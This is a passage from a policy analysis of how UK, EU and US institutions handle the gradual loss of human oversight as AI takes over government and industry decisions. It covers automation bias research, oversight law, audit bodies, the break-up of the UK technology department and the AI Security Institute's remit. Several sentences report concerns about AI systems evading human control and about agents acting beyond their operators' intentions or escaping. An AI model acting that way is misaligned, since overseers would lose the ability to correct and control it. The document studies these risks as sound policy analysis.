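These arrangements would be of little use against a gradual loss of control, because officials usually describe loss of control as something an AI system does. In a Lords debate, a peer quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warning of autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March a parliamentarian asked how the technology department defined loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. In reply, Narayan referred to models behaving in unintended ways and to AISI's research on whether they could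 evade control (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, describes a slower process in which small safety gaps do not look like a problem until they accumulate. He says AI is already shaping decisions on welfare, tax and healthcare, often before anyone has explicitly approved its role.

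### How oversight can decline while everyone follows the rules

Suppose an official in a benefits office reviews 12 cases an hour. Her office introduces an AI system that drafts the decisions, and managers gradually raise her target to 40 an hour. She still signs every decision, but she now has 90 seconds for each case instead of five minutes.

Suppose also that 5% of her own decisions used to be wrong, and that 5% of the AI system's drafts are wrong. She checks as many randomly chosen drafts as she can, spending five minutes on each and correcting every error she finds. She signs the rest without reading them.

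| One official, seven-hour day | Without AI | With AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions signed | 84 | 280 |
| Average time per decision | 5 minutes | 90 seconds |
| Files read in full | 84 | 84 |
| Files signed unread | 0 | 196 |
| Wrong decisions issued | about 4 | about 10 |
| Share of decisions that are wrong | 5% | 3.5% |

The office has improved by the usual measures, deciding more than three times as many cases and getting a smaller share of them wrong. But 70% of the files have not been read by a person, so if the system starts to misjudge one group of applicants, the office may take a long time to notice.

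The office would also struggle to go back to working without the system. For example, it might now need 30 officials instead of 100. If managers let the other 70 go, they could still switch the system off in theory, but most applicants would have to wait while the office recruited and trained replacements.

The office may have complied with every rule. A named, trained official signs each decision and can overrule the system at any time. The target might have risen from 12 to 15, then to 20, without any manager deciding that the files should go unread. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push whole societies in the same direction, but the office would have this problem even if their forecast were wrong.

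Something similar has happened with much simpler software. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer program flagged claims that did not match a list of approved tests and treatments, and doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment for routine claims.

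### Do human reviewers catch AI's mistakes?

The evidence on whether human reviewers catch AI errors is mixed, and working conditions seem to matter as much as the reviewers themselves. In a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists often accepted wrong AI suggestions, but they were reading images in an experiment, and officials may behave differently.

The most encouraging study comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the system when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to overrule it. Staff could see other information about the family, which probably helped them notice that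 a score made no sense.

In the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments with a total of 2,854 people, including 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than advice from a human expert. This is evidence against special deference to machines, but an official who trusts both kinds of advice too readily would still miss an AI system's mistakes.

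From 2014, Polish job centres used a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to figures obtained by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group. Panoptykon found that clerks often lacked the time to question the result, though the low rate alone does not prove that they failed to check, since the system might have been right nearly every time. Poland abolished the system in 2019, after its constitutional court ruled against the way the government had introduced it.

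Reviewers may also get worse at catching mistakes as AI makes fewer of them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An official checking an AI system that makes one mistake in a hundred cases has a similar task.

Lawmakers often assume that a human reviewer will solve the problem. Green (2022) examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight can make a flawed system look safe while shifting the blame to front-line staff. He would require agencies to show that the proposed oversight works before they adopt a system. This seems better than requiring only a signature, although agencies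 would need to run trials that few now attempt.

### Does every decision need a person?

Human review sometimes makes decisions worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two alone. Where the AI was more accurate than the people, adding people tended to reduce accuracy. A rule requiring officials to reconsider every case could therefore harm some of the applicants it was meant to protect.

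Many automatic decisions also cause little concern. Banks' computers block suspicious card payments within a fraction of a second, too quickly for an employee to review each one first. But a customer can call someone at the bank with the authority to unblock the card, and the bank can change the system if it blocks too many honest customers.

Oversight depends on whether people can understand how a system works, successfully contest its mistakes and manage without it, more than on how many decisions a person signs. An agency could review fewer individual decisions and still preserve these abilities by checking random samples thoroughly, giving appeals to officials who have not seen the AI's answer, and keeping enough trained staff to run the service by hand for a while. These measures would cost some of the money the AI saves, so agencies with tight budgets have an incentive to skip them.

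### What the law requires

#### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act contains the most detailed duties on human oversight. They apply to "high-risk" systems, including many that public authorities, employers and banks use to decide on benefits, jobs or credit. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and overrule their results, and stop them. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

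These duties were to apply from August 2026. In May that year, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

National regulators will enforce the duties, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Each country decides whether its regulators can fine public authorities, so a benefits office may face no fine.

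The Act sets no limit on caseload. A regulator could argue that an overseer with 90 seconds per case cannot do the job properly, but would have to prove this separately for each system. The Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision, provided they do not profile people. An agency might use one such tool to summarise files, another to translate letters and a third to sort cases by urgency. Each could be harmless alone, but together they would determine most of what the official sees.

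#### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. An organisation can generally make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed. It must usually let people contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

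Companies cannot avoid these rules by having an employee sign off on decisions without reviewing them. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to dismiss drivers was little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. These rulings give applicants in the benefits office a plausible case, but an applicant has to suspect that the official barely looked at her file and then find evidence of it.

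The UK inherited these rules and loosened them in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the three exceptions, although stricter limits still apply to sensitive information such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it or contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

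The Act did make one helpful change, which was to define a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it and to let ministers specify in regulations what counts as meaningful. They could use this power to exclude approvals given too quickly for the reviewer to have read the file.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which the Act is replacing with a commission, enforces these rules. It can inspect an organisation, order it to stop using data in a particular way and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Since 2022 it has usually reprimanded public bodies rather than fining them, because fining a hospital or council takes money from the people who use it. But a reprimand gives an overstretched public body little reason to hire more reviewers.

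#### American federal guidance

The United States has no equivalent general law. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued guidance for federal agencies using "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, and provide suitable human oversight and a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system.

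Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for instance if it would seriously disrupt important work, and must report the waiver to OMB. So the agency that benefits from the savings is also the main judge of its own oversight. The guidance does not apply to national security systems, private companies such as Cigna, or the state governments that decide most claims for unemployment insurance, food aid and Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes).

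| Rule | Who enforces it | One system or the total share of decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, mostly from December 2027 | National regulators | One system |
| EU data protection law | National data protection authorities and courts | One type of decision, or one person's case |
| UK data protection law, as changed in 2025 | ICO and courts | One type of decision, or one person's case |
| US federal guidance of 2025 | Agencies themselves, with OMB supervising | One use of AI, with yearly lists for each agency |

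Lawmakers wrote the rules this way because a person harmed by a decision needs a remedy, and a regulator needs a specific organisation to hold responsible. But if a hundred agencies each delegate a little more work to AI every year, they may all comply with the rules while the government as a whole loses the staff and knowledge to do that work without it.

### Auditors, registers, ombudsmen and financial regulators

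#### Audit offices

Audit offices can look across a whole government, and they have started to count AI systems. The UK's National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies for a 2024 report and found that 37% had deployed AI. The US Government Accountability Office found that the number of AI uses at 11 federal agencies nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in detail, and six failed its basic requirements. In 2024 it surveyed 70 public organisations and found 433 AI systems, more than half of which had no risk assessment.

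These figures are a reasonable guide to how widely governments use AI, but not to how much they have delegated, because each system counts once whether it sorts a small museum's letters or drafts four million benefit decisions a year. Auditors could ask for better figures, such as how many decisions start with an AI draft and how often officials change it. They can demand the records and publish embarrassing results, but they cannot order a department to delegate more slowly.

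#### Algorithm registers

An algorithm register is a public list of the automated tools a government uses. The UK made its version, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, compulsory for central government departments in 2024. A year later, the Commons Public Accounts Committee found that departments had published only 33 records. The number has grown since, but a register that relies on departments to report their own tools will always be incomplete. The Dutch auditors found that only 5% of the 433 AI systems were listed in the national register.

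The British form is better designed than these numbers suggest. It covers how often staff use a tool, what part people play in the decision and how someone can appeal. If departments completed it consistently every year, researchers could combine their answers to estimate how people's part in decisions was changing.

#### Ombudsmen

An ombudsman investigates complaints from people who believe a public body has treated them unfairly, which can expose failures that a software audit would miss. In 2017 the Dutch national ombudsman criticised the tax authority for its harsh treatment of 232 families who claimed childcare benefit. The authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and had used a self-learning algorithm to help choose which claims to check. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, more than three years after the ombudsman's report.

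An ombudsman can usually only recommend a remedy. It also depends on people complaining, and most applicants cannot tell whether an official read their file for five minutes or ten seconds. The British parliamentary ombudsman covers government departments, the European Ombudsman covers only EU institutions, and the United States has no national equivalent.

#### Financial regulators

Financial regulators come closer than most public bodies to measuring how much firms delegate decisions to AI. In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked 118 firms how they used AI. About 55% of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Nearly half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had supplied it.

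That last answer suggests that people can have less control in practice than they do on paper, as in the benefits office. The survey counted uses rather than decisions, but it would be easy to extend it to decisions, and firms have good reason to answer their regulator.

British banks and insurers must name senior managers who are personally responsible for particular parts of the business. These managers cannot avoid responsibility by blaming an algorithm, and the FCA can fine or ban those who fail to take reasonable care. The rule has no direct equivalent in most of the civil service, where ministers may answer to Parliament for systems they did not know existed. But financial regulators do not cover hospitals, police forces or benefits offices, so they could be responsible for only part of this risk.

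### The five-part test applied to human oversight

| Condition | UK: ICO | US: OMB | EU: national AI and data protection authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated duty | Partly: protecting people from significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Partly: supervising federal agencies' use of high-impact AI | Partly: the same as the ICO, plus the AI Act's oversight duties from December 2027 |
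| Measurement | No: it can inspect one organisation but does not track the total | Partly: yearly lists of AI uses, but not of decisions | Partly: a planned database of high-risk systems, but not of decisions |
| Power to act | Partly: orders and fines, case by case | Partly: it can press federal agencies, which can grant themselves waivers | Partly: orders and fines for one system, with possible exemptions for public bodies |
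| Staff and money for this risk | Partly: staff who cover all of data protection | Partly: chief AI officers, who also promote AI use | Partly: varies by country |
| Someone who answers for it | Partly: its leaders answer to MPs for data protection | Partly: its director answers to Congress for guidance to agencies | Partly: split among countries and regulators |

The EU will come closest to having a body responsible for the loss of human oversight once the AI Act's oversight duties apply, because its rules will cover both the people who build a system and those who use it. Until then, the UK's regulator has similar powers to its European counterparts, and ministers can strengthen those powers without a new Act. In the United States, the oversight duty rests on guidance that a president could withdraw at any time.

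The Cabinet committee that Burnham created could cover both gradual and acute loss of oversight, since his first guardrail is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. But the measures he announced with the committee mainly concern frontier developers and cyberattacks, and the government has promised only to review whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should cover government services.

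In his October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that Britain's early child labour laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Oversight laws have a similar weakness today. An inspector visiting an office could find out within a few days how long officials spend on each case and how many deliberate errors they catch, but no regulator in the three jurisdictions routinely does this.

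Ministers could use their power to define meaningful human involvement by setting a minimum time per case. This would be easy to enforce but crude, because a disputed disability claim needs far more time than a change of address. Requiring reviewers to catch a certain share of planted errors would be closer to the law's purpose. Regulators would have to set the errors themselves, since an office that wrote its own test could make them easy to spot.

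## What is missed when responsibility is split among agencies?

An inspector could check how well one office oversees its AI system, but would not notice that the same industry had stopped training young staff and was buying all its software from two companies. To see that, someone would have to combine the findings of several agencies. None of the bodies described below has a duty to do so for the four effects, and in the UK it has become harder to tell who might take it on.

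### How the UK divided its technology department

In February 2025 Peter Kyle made the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) responsible for bias and safe adoption. In July 2026 Andy Burnham abolished DSIT and divided its work among the Cabinet Office, an enlarged business and science department, and the culture department.

DSIT (2026) published a formal account of its responsibilities on 14 July, about a week before it closed. The document records that cyber security moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in June 2025. Cyber security has since moved again, to the culture department, according to Computer Weekly's *Digital downgrade*.

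| Work | Who holds it now | What has lapsed or is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | Cabinet Office | Its location is settled |
| AI and the Future of Work Unit | AI Economics Institute, which absorbed it in June 2026 | Which department now shares the institute with the Treasury |
| AI assurance | Not named in the government's fact sheet | Whether it went to the Cabinet Office or the business department |
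| Fairness Innovation Challenge | Not named in the fact sheet | Whether anything will replace it |
| Online safety and misinformation | Culture department | Little, since one department now oversees Ofcom |
| Responsible AI in public services | Government Digital Service, now in the culture department | How it will work with the Cabinet Office, which promotes AI adoption |

Responsibility for AI assurance is the hardest to trace because it had already moved once before the technology department was broken up in 2026. In October 2025 Ian Murray, then a technology minister, told Parliament that the department had split up its Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. Work on AI assurance went to the AI Opportunities Unit, work on algorithmic transparency to the Government Digital Service, and the team studying public attitudes to Digital Inclusion (Murray (2025)). After the break-up, assurance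 could fit under either the Cabinet Office or the business department. MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) reports that the Cabinet Office took charge of overall AI strategy, while the business department kept some AI policy on growth, innovation and infrastructure.

The Fairness Innovation Challenge was a small competition launched in 2023 with about £400,000. Its four winning projects were due to finish in 2025, so it was nearly over when Kyle cited it as his department's way of dealing with bias. A competition can produce useful methods, but someone has to continue the work on bias after the grants end.

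The division also separates promoting AI use in government from recording it, which matters for human oversight. The Cabinet Office encourages departments to use AI, while the Government Digital Service, which works on algorithmic transparency, sits in the culture department. This could be healthy, because the people recording how departments use AI no longer answer to the people promoting it. But Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, calls the culture department "traditionally a minnow" and argues that the digital service owed its early success to the Cabinet Office's power over reluctant departments. Dunlop, however, recalls in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that the service struggled to bring about digital transformation from the Cabinet Office too.

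Online safety probably gained from the change, because the culture department now has sole oversight of Ofcom, which it used to share with DSIT. *Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, from the defence and security think tank RUSI, counts seven departments that had shared responsibility for online safety and information threats. It describes removing one as a simplification, but responsibility is still split among six, which is a lot.

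More than seven weeks after the announcement, ministers told the Commons science committee that they had still not settled which departments would be responsible for a few policy areas, MLex reports. They expected to do so by the end of September. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, works for both the Cabinet Office and the business department, but the Government Digital Service and its AI incubator are in neither.

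### Who in Britain could see the whole picture?

*AI to power change at the heart of government*, the press release on the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, mentions none of the four effects as a risk to monitor, although the taskforce looks like the obvious body to monitor them. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs the taskforce and reports directly to Burnham. Its remit, according to the release, is to transform public services and unlock growth. The release compares it with the taskforce that bought Covid vaccines, which had a single urgent goal and could tell whether it was succeeding. A taskforce with a similar goal for AI adoption has little reason to look for signs that adoption is going too far.

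In September Jade Leung became a security adviser to the taskforce and vice-chair of AISI. She was stepping back from her full-time post as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says a successor will be named "in due course". Her appointment adds to the taskforce's knowledge of security but does not extend its remit to employment or competition.

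Ministers' reports to Parliament have had a similar emphasis. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) described rapidly advancing models, a series of incidents in which agents went beyond their operators' intentions, and the government's response. It reported that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Ministers can report a trend like this because AISI measures it, but they have no comparable figure for how many decisions departments have delegated to AI.

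#### Risk registers

The National Risk Register lists emergencies that could seriously disrupt the UK, such as a pandemic or the failure of the electricity grid. Officials imagine a reasonable worst case for each, then estimate its likelihood and impact. They look two years ahead for malicious attacks and five for other events. Each risk has a lead department, so responsibility is clear. But the method only assesses distinct events, so it misses gradual changes such as a profession losing its skills over 15 years.

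The 2023 register treated AI as a "chronic" risk, one that builds up over time, and gave misinformation and lost economic competitiveness as examples. In 2025 the government published a separate analysis of chronic risks. The four effects fit better there, although the analysis is a planning aid and gives no agency new powers.

The government came closer to filling this gap in 2023, when it promised a central team to monitor AI risks across regulators and keep a risk register covering the whole economy. In February 2024 it said it would consult on the register that year, but it lost the general election in July. The fact sheet on the 2026 reorganisation does not mention the register.

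British regulators have a common reporting exercise on AI, but it is about growth. In January 2026 ministers asked 19 regulators to publish plans for enabling safe AI innovation and to report every year on how their approach had encouraged innovation and growth, according to an answer on Parallel Parliament. The template letter calls economic growth "a top priority" (Kendall and Kyle, 2026, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*). Ministers could also have asked each regulator in the same letter for two or three figures on lost skills, reliance on single suppliers or human review. The regulators were to work with DSIT, which closed less than six months later.

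#### Parliamentary committees

Commons select committees can question ministers on any of the four effects, but most scrutinise a single department, so they can also miss a problem that no department is responsible for. In autumn 2026 the business committee planned a hearing on trust and AI security, the culture committee questioned Ofcom, and the science committee was still establishing where DSIT's staff had gone.

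A committee can still make connections that an agency would not. In her September letter to Narayan about escaped AI agents, Chi Onwurah also raised an AI company's influence over the state. She asked about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, who chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic. ARIA spends public money on research, much of it related to AI. Onwurah called holding both roles a clear conflict of interest and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic (House of Commons).

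Joint committees of the Commons and Lords are less tied to departments. The Joint Committee on Human Rights has questioned Google, Microsoft, Meta and Narayan on AI. In a June 2026 debate, a peer proposed a cross-party committee of both Houses to take evidence on AI before the government legislates, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Such a committee could examine all four effects together, but one set up to prepare a single bill would normally disband after reporting.

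### White House offices, congressional watchdogs and the EU's scientific panel

In the United States, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president and coordinates research policy across agencies. Its work touches on labour displacement because it helped write the 2025 AI Action Plan, which gave the Labor Department a research hub on the subject. The plan mainly aimed to win a global race in AI, and it has no comparable programme for the other three effects.

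The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 created a US advisory committee whose subjects include how technological displacement might affect workers. The committee can recommend action to the president but cannot make an agency collect data or spend money.

The Government Accountability Office's 2025 assessment of generative AI's effects on people described five risks: unsafe systems, poor data privacy, weak cybersecurity, unintentional bias and lack of accountability. Only the last is close to the loss of human oversight. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment could study a technology's social effects before they became urgent, but Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

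Under the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The AI Office can then investigate the model. This should work well for a model with an unexpected ability to design pathogens, but it works poorly for structural risks because the experts would have to attribute the harm to a model. If 40 hospitals lost diagnostic skills while using six different systems, no single developer would be the right one to investigate.

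The panel also advises the AI Office on systemic risks more generally, so its members could propose research on dependence or market concentration. However, the law doesn't name any of the four effects as part of the panel's work.

### International reports

The *International AI Safety Report* has covered more of the four effects than most national bodies, but its coverage changes from year to year. The 2025 edition listed six systemic risks:

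- harm to labour markets
- a global divide in AI research and development
- market concentration and single points of failure
- environmental damage
- loss of privacy
- copyright infringement.

The 2026 edition has two such sections, on labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy. The autonomy section is a valuable addition because it covers the loss of skills and excessive trust in AI, which had no section of their own a year earlier. Market concentration lost its section because the editors narrowed the report to risks emerging at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement other bodies' work. The removal is therefore not evidence that concentration had become less serious. But a government that used the report as a checklist would have stopped considering that risk just as AI companies were becoming much richer.

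One of the other bodies is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose terms of reference the General Assembly agreed in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and produce a yearly summary of research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, excluding military uses. Under that wording, the panel could cover all four effects but doesn't have to cover any of them. It presents its findings to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose topics include AI's social and economic implications and human oversight.

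Both groups review existing research. They can tell governments that studies of young workers conflict, as the safety report does, but they cannot run a survey or demand payroll records. If no country measures how many official decisions begin with an AI draft, an international review will have no data on this to summarise.

### Can AI companies do the measuring?

AI companies collect some of the most detailed data on how people use their products. Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in February 2025, uses automated methods to sort conversations with its model Claude by work task, without staff reading them. It also estimates whether users are getting help with a task or delegating all of it. The share of conversations in which users delegated a whole task rose from 27% in the first report to 39% in the September 2025 report. Among businesses using Claude through their own software, about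 77% of use looked like automation.

No official survey is this detailed, and few could have detected such a shift within eight months. Anthropic also publishes much of the underlying data. But "automation" here describes how someone used Claude in a conversation, which doesn't show whether a job was lost. A manager who has Claude write a report may then dismiss an analyst, or may never have employed one.

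Each company also has data only on its own customers. Computing and mathematical tasks made up around 37% of Claude conversations in the index's first report. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that about 4% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans were about programming. Both figures could be correct, since the products attract different people and the studies define the categories differently. An official who had seen only one of them would misjudge how AI is spreading through the economy.

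The more serious problem is that the companies have an interest in the results. They choose the categories, decide when to publish and could stop publishing if the results became embarrassing. None of them can see what happens to people who lose their jobs and no longer have work accounts.

Company data therefore work well alongside official statistics but are a poor substitute for them. They would be much more useful if a statistics office set common definitions and every large provider had to report to it. The EU's Digital Services Act is a partial precedent, because it lets approved researchers demand data from very large platforms to study risks to society.

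### How five agencies could miss the same problem

Suppose ten British insurers each stop recruiting 40 trainee claims handlers a year because AI now assesses routine claims. After five years, the industry has trained 2,000 fewer people. All ten buy their AI systems from the same two suppliers.

| Body | What it would see | Why it might not act |
|---|---|---|
| Department for Work and Pensions | 400 fewer openings a year | The number is tiny nationally, and there are no redundancies |
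| Financial Conduct Authority | Faster payments and fewer complaints | Customers are better off |
| Information Commissioner's Office | A trained person who can review any claim | Each insurer complies with the law |
| Competition and Markets Authority | Two suppliers competing on price | Neither has bought or excluded a rival |
| AISI | Models that pass their security tests | The models are not dangerous |

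In the sixth year, one supplier doubles its prices and the other's system starts to undervalue flood claims. The insurers no longer have enough experienced staff to check the claims or process them by hand. A labour market effect has made the insurers dependent on their suppliers, which gives the suppliers more power and makes human review less effective. Yet each agency's judgement was reasonable given the facts it had.

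Financial regulators might catch part of this, because the Treasury can place a technology supplier under their supervision if its failure would threaten the financial system. Most industries have no such arrangement.

#### Data in the wrong place

Even an agency that suspected a wider problem might lack the records to confirm it. In the United States, the Census Bureau's figures on AI use and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) figures on employment come from separate lists of businesses. The Census Bureau's list includes tax information, much of which confidentiality law prevents it from sharing with the BLS. Census researchers can link AI use to employment in their own records, but such studies don't replace a regular official figure.

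In 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, the Government Accountability Office found no comprehensive data linking firms' adoption of advanced technologies to changes in their workforce. It recommended that the Labor Department find ways to track the connection.

Testing institutes hold information that other agencies could use. A labour ministry, for example, would benefit from knowing a few months early that unreleased models had become much better at bookkeeping. But developers share such details voluntarily and in confidence, and may stop if they expect a regulator to see them. The draft American bill on CAISI would bar regulators from using what developers disclose, which would protect the institute's access but keep its findings from agencies with the power to act.

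#### No agreed point at which to act

Each agency also has to decide how bad things must get before it intervenes. Suppose one agency tracks entry-level hiring, another unaided skill, a third market concentration and a fourth the time officials spend reviewing AI decisions. In the same year, all four figures are so bad that chance alone would produce each of them only one year in ten. An agency looking only at its own figure could sensibly wait for another year of data.

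If the indicators were independent, the probability of all four being that bad by chance would be 1 in 10,000 (0.1⁴). They are not fully independent, since a recession could both reduce hiring and push offices to process cases faster, so the real probability would be higher. Even so, someone who saw all four would have far better grounds for an investigation than any single agency had.

None of the UK plans for monitoring AI's structural effects sets a threshold at which an official must publicly explain a problem, as British monetary policy does for inflation. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below its 2% target, the Governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the Chancellor explaining why and what the Bank will do. The threshold doesn't dictate the Bank's response, and the Governor can argue that it is best to wait.

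### The case for leaving it to specialists

There are good reasons not to give one coordinator responsibility for all these risks. The Competition and Markets Authority can block a merger, and the data protection regulator can order an organisation to stop using someone's records, but the AI Taskforce has neither power. Specialists also know what to ask. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority learned how many financial firms only partly understood their AI because they already supervised those firms, which had good reason to reply.

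The government defends the break-up of DSIT on similar grounds, arguing in its fact sheet that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" and belong in the departments where they can have most effect (UK government). Even Onwurah, who criticised how ministers handled the change, said that embedding these subjects across government "has merit" (Civil Service World, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*). Employment officials are more likely to take AI seriously if it is part of their own job than if they can leave it to a technology ministry. Howse and Figueiredo (2026) report in *What will the UK tech ministry's abolition mean for policy and regulation?* that supporters expect a more joined-up approach eventually, while critics expect slower policymaking and weaker coordination.

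A coordinator at the centre of government is also easy to abolish. DSIT lasted a little over three years. Competition and data protection regulators have duties set by statute, so they are harder to abolish and usually outlast the ministers who appoint their leaders. And a unit that reports to the Prime Minister would be a poor judge of whether AI was giving the Prime Minister too much power.

Creating a new AI department would disrupt DSIT's staff again, soon after the last reorganisation. Dunlop puts the cost of reorganising departments at up to hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity. She thinks abolishing DSIT was a mistake, but recommends clearer responsibilities within the new structure instead of another reorganisation.

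These arguments are persuasive about legal powers, which should stay with the specialists, but much weaker about monitoring. In the insurance example, the agencies needed someone to look at five unremarkable findings together, which takes access to data and a small staff but no power to overrule the agencies.

British regulators could start from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which the competition, communications and data protection regulators founded in 2020 and the Financial Conduct Authority joined a year later. Its members already share research and plan joint work on AI. They could compare indicators without a new law, but none of them is responsible for employment, and the forum has no power of its own to make a government department hand over its figures.

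## Should security institutes take on these effects, or should another body?

Security institutes should probably study structural effects where their knowledge of AI models helps, and pass the findings to the agencies that have to respond to those effects. The institutes often see new models before anyone else in government. But they cannot tax, license or retrain anyone, and most of their experts study AI systems rather than labour markets or professions.

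### The argument over the 2025 renaming

Most of the public argument about what a security institute should cover has focused on the renaming of the British one. When Rishi Sunak founded AISI as Prime Minister in 2023, he said it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme dangers, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. After Peter Kyle renamed it, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, told reporters it was "unclear if there's still a plan to meaningfully address" a whole range of harms. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes him on the continuing need to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

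Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. He feared that if the government stopped looking at the data companies use to train AI, the most powerful internet platforms would make decisions about that data on their own. His worry was about concentrated power, although he did not ask AISI to study market power.

Kyle's department replied that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*. However, Sunak had included bias in the Institute's remit.

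The government has since abolished the department that was supposed to deal with bias, which supports Birtwistle's argument. There is less support for his argument on jobs, because ministers launched the AI and the Future of Work Unit 11 months after the renaming and the AI Economics Institute five months after that.

AISI gave up less when it was renamed the AI Security Institute than some critics claim. It was already working on societal resilience in 2024, as Araujo and colleagues recorded, and it kept that work after the renaming. It still describes itself as studying the "capabilities and impacts" of advanced AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, states, however, that the renaming excluded "broader societal harms" as well as bias. The paper's more important point is that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public if a developer refuses AISI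 access to a model.

### The case for a narrow remit

#### Scarce technical staff

Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe AISI's technical staff as its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. They don't want AISI to become a research funder or to lead the adoption of AI in public services. The Straits Times reports that AISI sees no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems. It would be a mistake to take engineers off that problem to design employment surveys.

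However, research on jobs or dependence mainly needs economists, sociologists and statisticians, who could not do the security tests anyway. If AISI hired ten of them at £100,000 each, including overheads, they would cost £1 million a year, about 1.5% of its £66 million budget. They would also take up some managers' and engineers' time, but this is a small burden for a body of that size. The same team would use more than a tenth of the American centre's $10 million budget, so the argument that this work would draw resources from security testing is much stronger there.

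Cavanaugh and Camilleri object to AISI doing work that others could do just as well, but they do want it to take on the new work of helping to build a British industry of firms that check AI systems. They accept that this would need a political decision to widen AISI's mandate. Whether others could do the work just as well is a better test of what AISI should take on than whether the subject counts as security.

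#### Cooperation from AI companies

AISI relies on companies to share their models voluntarily, and Kyle told Parliament that its work was based on partnerships with them. A company might share less if AISI also published estimates of how many jobs that company's products would replace.

The best-documented interruption to AISI's access so far had a different cause. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A US official justified it partly by saying "they're American companies". The administration later reversed the decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI's focus on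 security did not prevent the gap in access, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri put at 17 days.

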